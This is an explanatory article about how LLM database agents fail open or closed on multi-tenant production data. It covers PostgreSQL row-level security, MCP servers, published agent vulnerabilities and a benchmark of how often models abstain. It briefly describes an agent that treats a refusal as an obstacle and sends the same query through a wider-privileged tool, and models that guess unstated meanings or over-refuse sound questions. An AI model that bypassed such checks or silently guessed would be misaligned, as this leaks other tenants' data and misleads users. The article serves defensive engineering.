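# Fail-open and fail-closed behaviour in AI agents that query production databases

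## What failing open and failing closed mean for a database agent

A database agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions in ordinary language by querying a database. Companies connect these agents to their production databases, the live databases on which the business runs, so that a support clerk or a customer can get a figure without learning a query language. Eventually an agent will lack something it needs, such as a record of who is asking or an up-to-date description of the database. In security engineering, a system fails open if it lets an operation proceed when it cannot complete a check or lacks a required fact, and fails closed if it stops the operation instead. For a database agent, the operation can be running a query or giving the user an answer, so the agent may fail open twice in one request.

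### From a question to an answer

An imaginary firm runs order software for 200 companies and keeps all their orders in one table. Each company is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the database with others. Last month 26,000 orders failed, and 130 of them belonged to tenant 17. An employee of tenant 17 asks the agent how many orders failed last month. The employee can only sensibly mean tenant 17's own orders, so the right answer is 130.

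The model has no direct view of the table. It works from text: the question, the developer's instructions and a description of the schema, meaning the tables, columns and types of the database and the relations between them. From this text it writes a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. A correct query would look roughly like this:

```sql
SELECT count(*)
FROM orders
WHERE tenant_id = 17
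  AND status = 'failed'
  AND created_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND created_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

The line with the number 17 states the tenant scope, which is the tenant whose rows this request may read, plus any narrower limit on those rows. Without that line, the query is still valid SQL and still returns a number.

The model runs the query by calling a tool, which is ordinary software that the developer has made available to it. Some tools perform one fixed operation, such as counting a tenant's failed orders in a given month, and accept only the month as input. A general SQL tool accepts any SQL the model writes. Developers have reason to prefer the general tool because they don't have to foresee every question, but it also runs queries they never considered.

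Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Its specification distinguishes the host, which is the application built around the model; the client, which is a connector inside the host; and the servers, which provide context and capabilities. An MCP server for a database is a program that offers database tools to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's developer kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Downloads are a poor measure of systems in use, but the standard is clearly widespread.

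The call is a short structured message. A sample published with the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) contains the method (`tools/call`), the tool name (`search`) and one argument, the word "otters". With a general SQL tool, the argument would be the whole query. The server then connects to the database under a database role, an account with its own permissions, and the query runs under that role. The connection does not identify the person at tenant 17 unless the developer has arranged it. If the role can read the whole orders table, so can the query. Row-level security can narrow this access through rules inside the database that decide which rows each role can see.

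The rows come back to the model as text, together with a field named `isError` that is true if the call failed. The model reads the text and writes a sentence for the user.

### Four ways to carry on

Hansen, in *A production AI database agent should not always try harder*, a short post of mid-2026, lists four situations in which a tool keeps going although something is unclear. The post promotes a vendor and reports no measurements, so it is no evidence of how often these things happen. The list is a handy one all the same, because each item belongs to a different point in the sequence from question to answer. Applied to the orders example, the four cases look like this:

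| Case | What goes wrong | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tenant scope | No tenant reaches the server, and the query runs without the tenant filter | "26,000 orders failed" |
| Stale schema context | Midway through the month the firm moved order status to a new column; the query counts from the old one | "61 orders failed" |
| Truncated result | The query lists the orders instead of counting them, and the tool returns only the first 100 | "100 orders failed" |
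| Write inside a general SQL tool | The user adds "and clear them", and the agent sends an update through the tool it uses for questions | "130 orders failed", and the next count gives 0 |

Stale schema context is a description of the database, given to the model, that is out of date. A truncated result is one cut short by a limit on rows, size or time. In all four cases the agent lacked something the operation required: the tenant's identity, confirmation that the schema description was current, confirmation that the result was complete, or permission to change data.

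The harms differ, however. The answer 26,000 is wrong by a factor of 200 and also discloses a fact about the other 199 tenants, some of whom may be competitors. The answers 61 and 100 are false, and a manager at tenant 17 may act on them, but they disclose nothing about other tenants. In the last case, the answer is right but the table is damaged.

### What the two terms exclude

A system fails open or fails closed only when it cannot complete a check or lacks a required fact. Suppose a user at tenant 17 asks for tenant 18's orders, and the server establishes that the user has no right to them. The server has completed its check and enforces the result, so this is not failing closed. It would fail closed if it stopped because it could not establish who the user was.

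After an ordinary error, such as a misspelt column name or a dropped connection, whether the system fails open or closed depends on the recovery. In its documentation for developers, Model Context Protocol's *Errors* distinguishes between tool errors, which are normal replies with `isError` set to true that the model reads and recovers from, and protocol errors, which the model never sees. If the model corrects a misspelt column name and tries again, the recovery is safe. If the server reports that it cannot find the user's tenant and the model's next attempt leaves out the tenant filter, the system has failed open, even though it reported the error correctly.

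An agent can also give a wrong answer without failing open. The model may have the right tenant, a current schema and a complete result, but interpret "last month" as the past thirty days when the user meant the previous calendar month. Every check completes, but the number is wrong. Failing closed does not protect against this kind of mistake, so a system is not necessarily safe just because it refuses whenever it is unsure.

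A clarifying question suspends the operation without ending it. Under the current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server may respond to a tool call with a request for more input, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. No query needs to run in the meantime, so this resembles failing closed, except that the request remains pending. Asking works only when the user can supply what is missing, such as whether "last month" means September. It cannot establish permission, because typing 18 does not give a user the right to tenant 18's orders.

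Both the model and the tool can stop a request. The model abstains when it declines to write a query for a question it cannot ground in the database, such as how many customers were annoyed by a failed order when no table records annoyance. A tool that declines to run a query can return a refusal message, which is a structured reply that gives the reason.

Failures can also be loud or silent. A loud failure is easy to notice, usually because it raises an error. A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete outcome that raises no error and looks like success. In every row of the table above, `isError` would be false because the tool did run the query it received. Agents that fail open often fail silently too, but the two properties are separate. For example, an agent that empties the orders table by mistake has failed open, but the firm will find out within minutes.

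### Where the terms come from

The preference for stopping is much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and grants it only when conditions permit.

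They argue that when a designer makes a mistake in a mechanism that explicitly grants permission, it tends to refuse people who should have access, and someone quickly notices. A mistake in a mechanism that explicitly excludes people tends to let the wrong ones in, which "may go unnoticed in normal use". Security courses still teach the passage, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces the page in *Principles*, a lecture for students in San Diego.

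The firm with 200 tenants could write its rule for tenant 17 in either style. A rule by exclusion would list the 199 tenants whose orders must stay hidden. If the firm signs a 201st tenant and forgets to extend the list, users at tenant 17 can read the new tenant's orders, and neither tenant has any reason to report a problem. A rule by permission would name only tenant 17. If an engineer mistypes the number as 717, users at tenant 17 get no orders and complain the same morning.

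The same paper's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check authority on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that this implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. An agent has no such way if its server does not receive the tenant's identity.

The 1975 argument is about access, so it applies directly to the missing tenant and the hidden write. It applies only by extension to the stale schema and the truncated result, since in those cases nobody reads a row that they should not. Its reasoning about detection still holds there. A user notices when an agent declines to report a partial count, but has no particular reason to doubt the figure 100 if the agent reports it.

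Failing open later became an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware flaws. MITRE's *CWE-636*, which dates from 2008 and cites the 1975 paper, describes a product designed to respond to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options, such as the most permissive access rules. The entry attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the intended machine. If the switch's address table overflows, which an attacker can cause, the switch may start broadcasting messages to every machine. The network still appears to work because the intended recipients get their messages, but an eavesdropper gets copies too.

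This definition fits database agents, except that it refers to a fallback that the design requires. In a conventional program, a developer wrote the fallback and a reviewer can find it in the code. A model with a general SQL tool can produce the fallback at run time by writing a query with no tenant filter, even though the code doesn't provide for it.

Few cases have been published. GCVE's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')* lists 129 vulnerabilities under CWE-636. MITRE noted in 2008 that design faults seldom reach public reports, so the number is a weak guide to how common the flaw is. One advisory in the list, from June 2026, covers OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, whose handlers for the chat service Mattermost could "fall open when channel type was missing". As with the missing tenant, the software proceeds without a required fact. The publisher later withdrew the advisory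 as a duplicate of another.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the eighth edition of the software-security foundation's ranking, introduced a category for the mishandling of exceptional conditions, in tenth place. The category contains 24 CWE entries on improper error handling, logical errors, failing open and related faults. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists CWE-636 alongside ordinary programming faults, such as failing to handle a missing parameter or to check a return value. A database agent can commit both faults, for example by mishandling a missing tenant parameter or ignoring a truncation notice in a tool's output. OWASP collected data on more than 2.8 million applications for the ranking but did not measure agents as a class, so the new category shows that practitioners recognise the problem, but not how common it is in database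 agents.

### Which direction is safe

Stopping is not always the safe choice. An electric lock on an office corridor door should release in a fire, because the people inside matter more than anything an intruder might take, but the lock on an unoccupied strongroom should hold even then. The safe direction depends on what the door protects, and it can differ between the two sides of the same door. Smith's 2012 review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

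Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*, argues that the rule "when in doubt, deny" depends on Saltzer and Schroeder's unstated assumption that people use the system to obtain information. If so, a refusal does no harm, since the user still has the information they had before. The assumption no longer holds once software controls physical things. Massacci cites a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection in an attack. The heaters rebooted repeatedly to try to restore the connection and eventually shut down the heating. Residents had a freezing week before someone manually reconnected the system behind a firewall.

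An agent that only reads orders is on the information side of this division, which is the main reason refusal is the better default for it. Massacci's premise is not quite true even there, because a manager who cannot find out during an outage how many orders are failing does lose something. Writes are less simple, because an agent that cancels an order and then stops before releasing the stock leaves the firm worse off than if it had never begun or had finished.

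### A closed check in an open system

One check that fails closed is not enough to make the system safe. Suppose the firm has written its row-level security rules so that a request without a tenant ID can read no rows, and the server drops the tenant ID from a request. The database returns a count of 0 with no error, and the agent tells the user at tenant 17 that no orders failed last month, whether or not any did.

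The database check failed closed, as its designer intended, and no other tenant's data leaked. But the system as a whole failed open, because it reported an answer without a fact it needed. It also failed silently, since the user received welcome news and no sign that anything was wrong.

Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125256 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open') in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a real case with a similar structure. OpenClaw ran a security scan when a user installed a plugin, but a failed scan did not block installation, so the user could still choose to install the untrusted package. Cybersecurity Help rated the risk as low and knew of no public exploit.

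MITRE recommends that programs that must fail should fail closed, and mentions signalling the next process downstream so that it can detect the problem immediately. In the orders example, such a signal would distinguish a count of 0 from a count the database could not make because it had no tenant. The server would have to send the agent a refusal message instead of 0, and the agent would have to tell the user why the query was refused. Even this may not be enough if the agent treats the refusal as an obstacle and has a second tool with a wider database role, because it can then send the same query through that tool.

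## Fixing whose data the agent may read

If the model leaves out the tenant filter, the query from the orders example still runs without an error but returns 26,000 instead of 130. A user at tenant 17 may well notice that the figure is too high, but only after the agent has disclosed information about other tenants' orders.

To prevent this, the system needs a trustworthy source for the tenant's identity and a place to filter data by that identity. The filter can be applied in at least five places, and its behaviour differs most between them when the tenant is unknown.

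| Where the filter lives | If the tenant is unknown | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | The model writes a query anyway, with a guessed filter or none | Almost nothing |
| A tool argument that the model fills in | The model can supply a number from the conversation | A tool that adds the filter |
| A query rewriter, which adds the filter to the model's SQL | The code refuses the query or passes it on unfiltered, depending on how the developer wrote it | A parser that copes with every form of SQL the model may write |
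| Row-level security | The database raises an error, returns no rows or returns all rows, depending on the policy | Policies on every table, and care with roles and connections |
| A separate database for each tenant | The server has no database to connect to, unless somebody configured a default | 200 databases to maintain, and 200 queries for one total |

Many teams first try to restrict the agent's data access through the prompt. PAR Technology's *Multi-tenant LLM analytics with row-level security*, a post by Mondal on AWS's artificial-intelligence blog, describes how a company that serves more than 300 restaurant businesses first planned to give the model the customer's ID and tell it to filter every query. The company dropped the idea because a model can apply the filter ten thousand times in a row and omit it the next time. That figure is illustrative, but the company's system handles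 thousands of queries a day, so even that low rate would mean an unfiltered query every few days. A model also seldom notices that a condition is missing, so it is unlikely to stop if the developer's code leaves the ID blank.

When the tenant ID is a tool argument, the tool always filters by tenant, but the model supplies the ID. If the model isn't given an ID, it will most likely take one from the conversation, where a user can type anything. Engineered Insight's *One Missing Predicate Away from a Breach* therefore recommends taking the tenant from the authenticated session and attaching it to the request where neither the user nor the model can change it. The database company Tinybird does this in its MCP server, which reads the row scope from the caller's access token. The model then has no tenant argument to fill in, and ordinary code can detect a missing tenant.

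### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

Row-level security applies to every query that runs under a role, whoever wrote the query. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, it is off by default, according to the documentation page *Row Security Policies*, so any role with permission to read a table can read all its rows. Once the table's owner enables row security, a role can read only the rows that a policy allows, or none if the owner has written no policy.

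Row security therefore fails closed once someone has enabled it, but it is off by default on each new table. If the firm adds a refunds table, lets the agent read it and forgets to enable row security, the agent can read every tenant's refunds.

A policy is a condition that the database evaluates for each row, normally before any condition in the query itself. The firm could write this one, where `agent` is the role under which the agent's queries run:

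```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY one_tenant ON orders TO agent
  USING (tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id')::int);
```

Before running the model's query, the server sets `app.tenant_id`, a setting the firm created, to the user's tenant. The policy compares this value with the tenant number in each row, so the query now returns 130 even if the model leaves out the tenant filter.

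The second line of the code uses `FORCE` to apply the policies to the table's owner, who normally bypasses row security. Without it, the policy would have no effect if the agent connected under the account that created the orders table, even though the policy would look correct. Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute always bypass row security, even with `FORCE`. The agent's role should therefore own no tables, lack `BYPASSRLS` and have permission to read only the tables it needs.

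Views can be a less obvious way around row-level security. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and a developer may give the agent a few clearly named views in place of an awkward schema. By default, according to PostgreSQL's *CREATE VIEW*, the database applies the policies of the view's owner and ignores those of the role that queries it. CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* explains that this is because PostgreSQL also checks permissions on the underlying tables as the view's owner. If that owner is exempt from the policies, everyone who can query the view can read all tenants' orders.

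Since PostgreSQL 15, the `security_invoker` option has made the database apply the caller's policies to a view instead of the view owner's. The developer must set it on each view. Chavez, in *Add SECURITY_INVOKER_VIEWS option to CREATE DATABASE*, calls the option easy to miss and proposes a setting that would turn it on for every new view in a database.

### When the tenant setting is absent

Suppose the server loses the tenant and runs the query without setting `app.tenant_id`. The result now depends on a few words in the policy. The function `current_setting` throws an error if the setting does not exist, unless the caller passes a second argument that permits a missing value, as *Improve documentation regarding custom settings, placeholders, and the administrative functions*, a proposed patch to the PostgreSQL manual, spells out. With that argument the function returns NULL, the database's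 marker for an unknown value. The firm could write any of these three conditions:

```sql
-- 1. Raises an error
tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id')::int

-- 2. Returns no rows
tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id', true)::int

-- 3. Returns all rows
tenant_id = current_setting('app.tenant_id', true)::int
  OR current_setting('app.tenant_id', true) IS NULL
```

On a new connection, the first condition stops the query. The second compares each tenant number with NULL, a comparison that is never true, so the count is 0. The third is true for every row, so the count is 26,000.

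A developer might write the third condition so that nightly jobs and company-wide reports, which have no tenant, keep working. But the policy cannot distinguish them from a request that has lost its tenant. The first two conditions both protect the data, but only the first gives the server an error it can turn into a refusal message.

Connections that have already served a request behave differently. Konkov, in *BUG #15646*, reported in 2019 that after a setting's value has expired with its transaction, the setting reads as an empty string until the connection closes, and no longer as NULL. Talpa, in *set_config with is_local parameter true escapes transaction boundaries*, found the same in version 15. An empty string is not a valid integer, so on such a connection all three conditions raise an error, even the third. (If the firm stored its tenant IDs as text, none of them would raise an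 error there, and all three would return no rows.)

This makes the third condition hard to catch in testing. The query may fail safely every time in a test suite that reuses its connections, while in production the first request on a fresh connection returns every tenant's rows.

The setting is also reliable only if the model cannot change it. PostgreSQL lets a session change such a setting with a command or with a function call inside an ordinary `SELECT`, so a general SQL tool has to reject both to keep the model from choosing the tenant again. A stricter design uses a separate database role for each tenant and a policy that checks the role's name, but the firm must then manage 200 roles and can no longer share connections between tenants.

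### Connections that keep the last tenant

Opening a database connection takes time, so servers often keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. A setting stays with its connection. PostgreSQL's *SET* states that a value set with the plain `SET` command lasts until the session ends, provided that any surrounding transaction commits.

Suppose the server sets `app.tenant_id` to 17 on a connection serving tenant 17, and the connection then returns to the pool. The next request to use it comes from tenant 42, but because of a bug the server doesn't set the tenant. The policy still uses 17, so the agent tells the user at tenant 42 that 130 orders failed, which is tenant 17's count. Even the strictest of the three conditions doesn't prevent this, because the setting is present. The user is unlikely to notice the error, because 130 is a believable number for a small company, whereas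 26,000 would look absurd.

`SET LOCAL` prevents this by tying the value to a transaction, a group of statements that the database treats as a unit:

```sql
BEGIN;
SET LOCAL app.tenant_id = '17';
-- the model's query runs here
COMMIT;
```

The value disappears when the transaction ends, whether it succeeds or fails. If the server then doesn't set a tenant for the next request, the policy reads an empty string and the query stops with an error. If a developer runs `SET LOCAL` outside a transaction, it produces a warning and has no other effect. The equivalent function gives no warning, as Konkov pointed out later in the same thread. Under the first policy condition, either mistake makes the query fail, so the developer finds out the first time the code runs on a new connection.

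Automatic retries can lose settings too. Magebit's documentation for its database tool for Magento, an online-shop platform, warns that after certain connection errors Magento reruns the statement on a new connection without the tool's session settings, which include a time limit. A tenant setting would be lost in the same way, and under a policy with an "or is null" clause the retry would return every tenant's rows. If the tool cannot set the time limit in the first place, for example because a proxy discards the command, it refuses the query, and the documentation lists no override.

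Row-level security does not cover copies of data outside the database. Engineered Insight mentions cached answers that reach the wrong session and prompts that include example queries from another tenant's environment. The developer has to attach the tenant to the cache and the store of example queries as well.

### Tables that the filter does not know

A query rewriter can have the right tenant and still leave a table unfiltered. WeKnora, Tencent's framework for searching and analysing documents with language models, has an agent with a tool that runs SQL. In March 2026, GitHub's *GHSA-2F4C-VRJQ-RCGV* (2026) disclosed that any signed-in tenant could read other tenants' data through this tool. NVD's *CVE-2026-30859 Detail* (2026), the US government's record of the flaw, lists API keys, model configurations and private messages among the exposed data.

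WeKnora's code contained two lists. One named the eight tables that the agent could query, and the other named the five tables to which the rewriter added a tenant filter. The tables for messages, models and embeddings (numerical representations of text used for search) were only on the first list. When a query touched one of them, it passed validation, but the rewriter had no rule for filtering that table and left the query unfiltered. The database then returned every tenant's rows, even though the code had the tenant's identity. Version 0.2.12 fixed the flaw.

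GitHub rates the vulnerability's severity as high, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-30859* (2026) rates it as medium, at 5.3 out of 10. GitLab assumes the attack is more difficult than GitHub does, and counts the need for an account as an obstacle. That obstacle is small for a firm like the one in the orders example, since every customer has an account.

The same gap can appear in code that a developer writes to prevent such leaks. Engineered Insight's post includes a sample validator that rejects a query without a tenant filter, but only if the query touches one of three listed tables. The validator also checks only that the tenant column appears among the query's conditions, so a query that filters for the wrong tenant passes. The post recommends row-level security as an independent second layer, which would block access to the wrong tenant's data. But the sample policy covers the same three tables,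 so neither layer would protect a fourth.

Magebit's tool denies access to every table by default. An administrator must list each table that the tool may read and map it to the permission that staff need to see the same records in the shop's admin pages. If a query names a table that isn't in the map, the tool refuses the query and reports the table and the setting to change. The list and the map both ship empty, and a fresh installation refuses even `SELECT 1`, which reads no table. According to the documentation, a list of forbidden tables would leave any table added by a future module readable by default.

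The administrator must write two entries per table before the agent can give its first answer. The map controls access to tables rather than rows, so it alone would not keep the data of 200 tenants separate. But if WeKnora had applied the same rule to its list of filters, the agent would have refused queries on three tables, and a developer would have had to decide how to filter each one.

### When the server does not know who is calling

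All these filters work only if the server can identify who is making the request. In 2026, Akamai, a network-security company, published vulnerabilities in three of the roughly 300 official MCP servers it had examined with an automated, AI-supported tool. This does not show that the other servers are safe.

One of the three servers connects agents to Apache Pinot, a database for real-time analytics. By default, it accepted requests from any machine that could reach it and did not require callers to sign in. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-410* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, the server ran every call with its own Pinot credentials, typically those of a privileged account. A caller who had not signed in could therefore read tables and, where the account allowed it, change their configuration. Security engineers call such a server a confused deputy because it uses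 its own authority on behalf of callers who lack that authority.

Akamai contacted StarTree, the company behind the server, on 30 September 2025. Two weeks later StarTree added a sign-in option, but it was off by default. Akamai lists version 1.1.0 as the last one affected, whereas OSV lists every release up to 3.0.1 and notes that an operator who followed the setup instructions still ended up with an open server. OSV's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 10.0, the maximum.

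Since version 3.1.0, released on 25 May 2026, the server by default listens only to its own machine, and it refuses web connections from other machines unless the operator has enabled sign-in. The advisory recommends that the program refuse to start in the unsafe configuration and name the setting that would correct it. The operator would then learn of the problem and could fix it before any user depends on the service.

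In *CVE-2026-49257*, the access-control vendor Permit.io proposes that the server also verify at start-up that it can check access tokens and reach the service that holds its permission rules. An outage in token checking or the permission service would then keep the agent offline. Sign-in does not separate tenants, because the repaired server identifies the caller but still connects to Pinot under its own account. A firm with many tenants would also need a row filter.

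### Taking the scope from the signed-in user

PAR's production system connects the two steps, from sign-in to row filter. Its users can have a scope narrower than their tenant. In the post's example, a franchise owner and a brand manager both ask for last week's total sales. The owner runs two restaurants in Chicago and should get $84,000. The manager oversees all 200 locations and should get $9.2 million. The system handles such a request in four steps:

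1. The request carries a tenant ID, a business ID and an ID for the individual user, and the caller's AWS credentials sign all three. If anyone alters an ID on the way, the signature no longer matches and the system rejects the request. The three IDs must also form a registered combination.
2. A model checks that the question refers to a figure the system supports, and asks the user to clarify if it does not.
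3. Ordinary code uses the IDs to write a set of named subqueries, which select only the rows that this user may see. No model takes part in this step.
4. A model receives the column names and types of those subqueries, without the schema of the underlying tables, and writes its query against them. The system joins the two pieces of SQL and runs them as one statement.

Neither the user's words nor the model's output can alter the filters from the third step, which is the main strength of the design. If the IDs are missing or wrong, the system stops before it builds anything for the model to query.

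The post explains its attack scenarios rather than reporting tests of them, and it claims too much in two of them. In one, a user at business 628 asks for business 544's data, and the post says the query fails because 544 is absent from the filtered rows. In ordinary SQL, filtering for an absent value returns an empty result without an error, so any denial has to come from another part of the system.

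A model could guess the name of a table it has never seen, despite the other claim that it cannot refer to such tables. A named subquery adds a name to a statement without hiding the tables in the database. The whole statement runs under one account, which must be able to read the underlying tables for the subqueries to work. A correct guess could therefore let the model read past the filter, unless the system rejects every name that is not on its list or the database enforces its own policies. A 2026 talk proposal on Hasgeek, a platform for technology events, combines such safeguards: table permissions, forced row-level security, a parser that rejects bad queries and a tool that refuses any call without its security context.

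Moving a scope like PAR's into PostgreSQL policies would also require looking up the user's locations in a second table, and PostgreSQL's documentation warns that such lookups can create race conditions. If an administrator withdraws a user's access and changes a row while that user's transaction is running, the policy may check the row's new contents against the user's old permission. The documentation recommends policies that depend only on values in the row itself where possible.

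### Reports that cover every tenant

For the firm's own operations manager, 26,000 is the right answer. The firm could make it available by adding the "or is null" clause to the policy or by giving the agent's role the bypass attribute, but with the first an ordinary request that loses its tenant can see everything, and with the second every request can. A separate role avoids this:

```sql
CREATE POLICY all_tenants ON orders
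  FOR SELECT TO reporting
  USING (true);
```

If the developer leaves out `TO reporting`, the policy applies to all roles. PostgreSQL combines policies with OR by default, so a row is visible if any one of them allows it, and this policy would cancel the tenant policy for the agent as well. Restrictive policies, which PostgreSQL combines with AND, can further limit the reporting role's access, for instance by requiring that it connect from the database machine itself.

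The server should use the reporting role only for staff whose sign-in entitles them to it, and only through a separate tool with its own connections. An ordinary request that has lost its tenant identifier then cannot reach the reporting role's wider view of the data, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

A company-wide report can also show too little. If the reporting job connects under the agent's role by mistake, with the tenant set to 17, the manager reads that 130 orders failed across the whole firm. PostgreSQL has a safeguard for this, intended for cases such as backups, where missing rows could be disastrous. Setting `row_security` to off makes a query fail with an error if a policy would have filtered the result, but does not bypass any policy. A reporting role with the bypass attribute can use the same check, but the attribute exempts the role from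 policies on every table, while the policy above opens only the orders table.

Tenants may have a legitimate interest in figures about other tenants, such as the average failure rate in their industry. If a group contains only two companies, either can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. Engineered Insight recommends setting a minimum group size for sensitive figures and watching for series of queries whose answers, when compared, would reveal information that no single answer does. The firm could also calculate the permitted averages in advance and store them in a separate table, so that the agent could answer the question without access to the underlying orders.

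## Deciding whether to answer, ask or refuse

Suppose the server has identified the user as belonging to tenant 17, and the database returns only that tenant's rows. The user asks, "How many customers were affected last month?" That month, 130 orders from 90 customers failed, and 55 of those customers reordered successfully within the hour. The answer is 90 if "affected" means everyone whose order failed, or 35 if it means only those who went without their goods. A query for either number would be valid SQL, stay within the tenant's data and return a believable result.

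Code can check many conditions without reading the question, such as whether the session identifies a tenant, whether the schema description matches the database, and whether the tool's database role is read-only. It cannot determine what the user meant. The query should run only if every check passes, so a check that fails or cannot finish should block it.

The meaning of "affected customers" is a matter of judgement. A model can at best estimate that one reading is more likely than the other, so the developer has to set a threshold for how likely a reading must be before the agent answers. If the threshold is too low, the agent reports 35 customers to a manager whose intended reading gives 90. If it is too high, the agent refuses questions that any clerk could answer.

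### How often models notice a flawed question

*PremiseSQL* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models detect that they should not write a query. The researchers took questions from Spider and BIRD, two standard collections of questions with reference SQL, and introduced one flaw into each. For eight of the nine types of flaw, a language model rewrote the question, and a second model and human reviewers then discarded about 85% of the results. For the ninth, the researchers altered the schema description. The final set has 1,800 flawed questions, 200 of each type, each paired with its original. The originals are needed because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score on the flawed ones alone.

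Sixteen models answered all 3,600 questions under three prompts. The plain prompt gave the schema and the question and asked for SQL, but the model could return nothing instead. The warning prompt added that the question might contain errors and told the model to check first whether the question was valid. The accusing prompt stated that the question was flawed, which was false for half of the questions.

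| Prompt | Flaws detected | Sound questions that got SQL | Flaws missed, of 100 | Sound questions refused, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.319 | 0.988 | 68 | 11 |
| Warning | 0.672 | 0.903 | 33 | 87 |
| Accusing | 0.931 | 0.523 | 7 | 429 |

The two middle columns are averages over the 16 models. The last two are calculated for an assumed mix of 1,000 questions, 100 of them flawed. With that mix, the warning prompt would miss about 66 flaws and refuse 78 sound questions. The real share of flawed questions may be higher, because *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial product in which 20% of users' questions were problematic.

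Under the plain prompt, the models scored only 0.177 for abstention, on a scale where 1 means they withheld SQL from every flawed question. They sometimes described the flaw in their explanation and wrote the query anyway. If an application runs the SQL and hides the explanation, the user never learns of the problem.

The models' performance depended heavily on the type of flaw. The next table shows their detection rates under the warning prompt, with examples of each type applied to the orders database.

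| Type of flaw | Example | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear intent | "Look at the failed orders" | 0.193 |
| Ambiguity | "Failed orders and refunds over $100" (does the limit apply to both?) | 0.242 |
| Missing part of the schema | The description given to the model lacks the status column | 0.586 |
| Missing constraint | "How many orders failed in the period?", with no period given | 0.611 |
| Concept with no counterpart in the data | "How many customers were annoyed?" | 0.757 |
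| Outside knowledge needed | "How many orders failed on public holidays?" | 0.861 |
| Not expressible in SQL | "How many orders will fail next month?" | 0.900 |
| Contradiction with the schema | "How many orders failed in each warehouse?", with no warehouses recorded | 0.923 |
| Contradiction within the question | "Orders placed before 1 September and after 30 September" | 0.972 |

Models are good at spotting impossible requests but poor at spotting ambiguous ones. "Affected customers" is the kind of ambiguous phrase they usually miss. A missing tenant filter is most like a missing constraint, which the models overlooked about four times in ten even after a warning. This is another reason to enforce tenant scope in code.

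Lin and colleagues classified 8,000 failures to find out what happens when a model misses a flaw. In 72.6% of them, the model made an assumption that neither the question nor the schema supported. For instance, when asked about "person with id 5" in a database that has actors but no persons, a model may look up an actor without saying so. Under the accusing prompt, such assumptions accounted for only 31% of failures, while in 58% the model treated partial evidence, such as a few sample rows, as conclusive.

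The study has limits. The flaws are artificial, the questions are in English, and the model has no user to consult. Language models graded the responses, although two human graders agreed closely with them on a sample of 2,160. Lin and colleagues also count every original question as sound, so a model loses marks for flagging a real ambiguity in one.

Results from the accusing prompt need particular caution because, unlike the other two, it contains no request for SQL and instructs the model to explain the problem. Some of the 429 refusals are therefore just the model following its instructions. A developer is also unlikely to tell a model that every question is flawed. Of the three prompts, the warning prompt is closest to what a firm might use.

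### Why models guess

Models may guess partly because of how developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that does not deduct marks for wrong answers. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score, so developers who optimise for the score end up with models that guess. The paper recommends changing how the main benchmarks are scored, because a separate test of honesty would have little effect while many other tests reward guessing.

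Text-to-SQL research has the same incentive. Its usual measure, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the model's query returns the same result as the reference query, so a withheld query counts as wrong.

The PremiseSQL results partly fit this account. A short warning raised detection from 0.319 to 0.672, so the models had an ability they were not using. But even after the warning they caught only 0.242 of ambiguous questions, which looks more like a failure to recognise the problem than a habit of guessing.

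Newer models do better without a warning, but still not well enough. Under the plain prompt, detection rose from 0.261 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to 0.417 for its newer GPT-6.1-Sol, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 0.492. With the warning, the difference between the two OpenAI models was no longer statistically significant. The weakness is not limited to SQL. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tested abstention on 20 datasets and is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions".

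### When an answer is worth the risk

A developer can correct the incentive by deciding what each outcome is worth. Let B be the benefit of a right answer, C the cost of a wrong one and R the cost of refusing, all in the same unit. If the answer is right with probability p, answering is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, and refusing is worth −R. The agent should answer only if

```text
p·B − (1 − p)·C  >  −R

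which gives

p  >  (C − R) / (B + C)
```

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a refusal scores −0.5 and a wrong answer scores −9. Answering then scores better on average than refusing only if the agent's probability of being right is above 8.5/10, or 0.85. If a wrong answer scores −99, that threshold rises to 98.5/100, or 0.985. The lower threshold might suit a figure that a manager glances at each morning, and the higher one a figure that goes into a contract.

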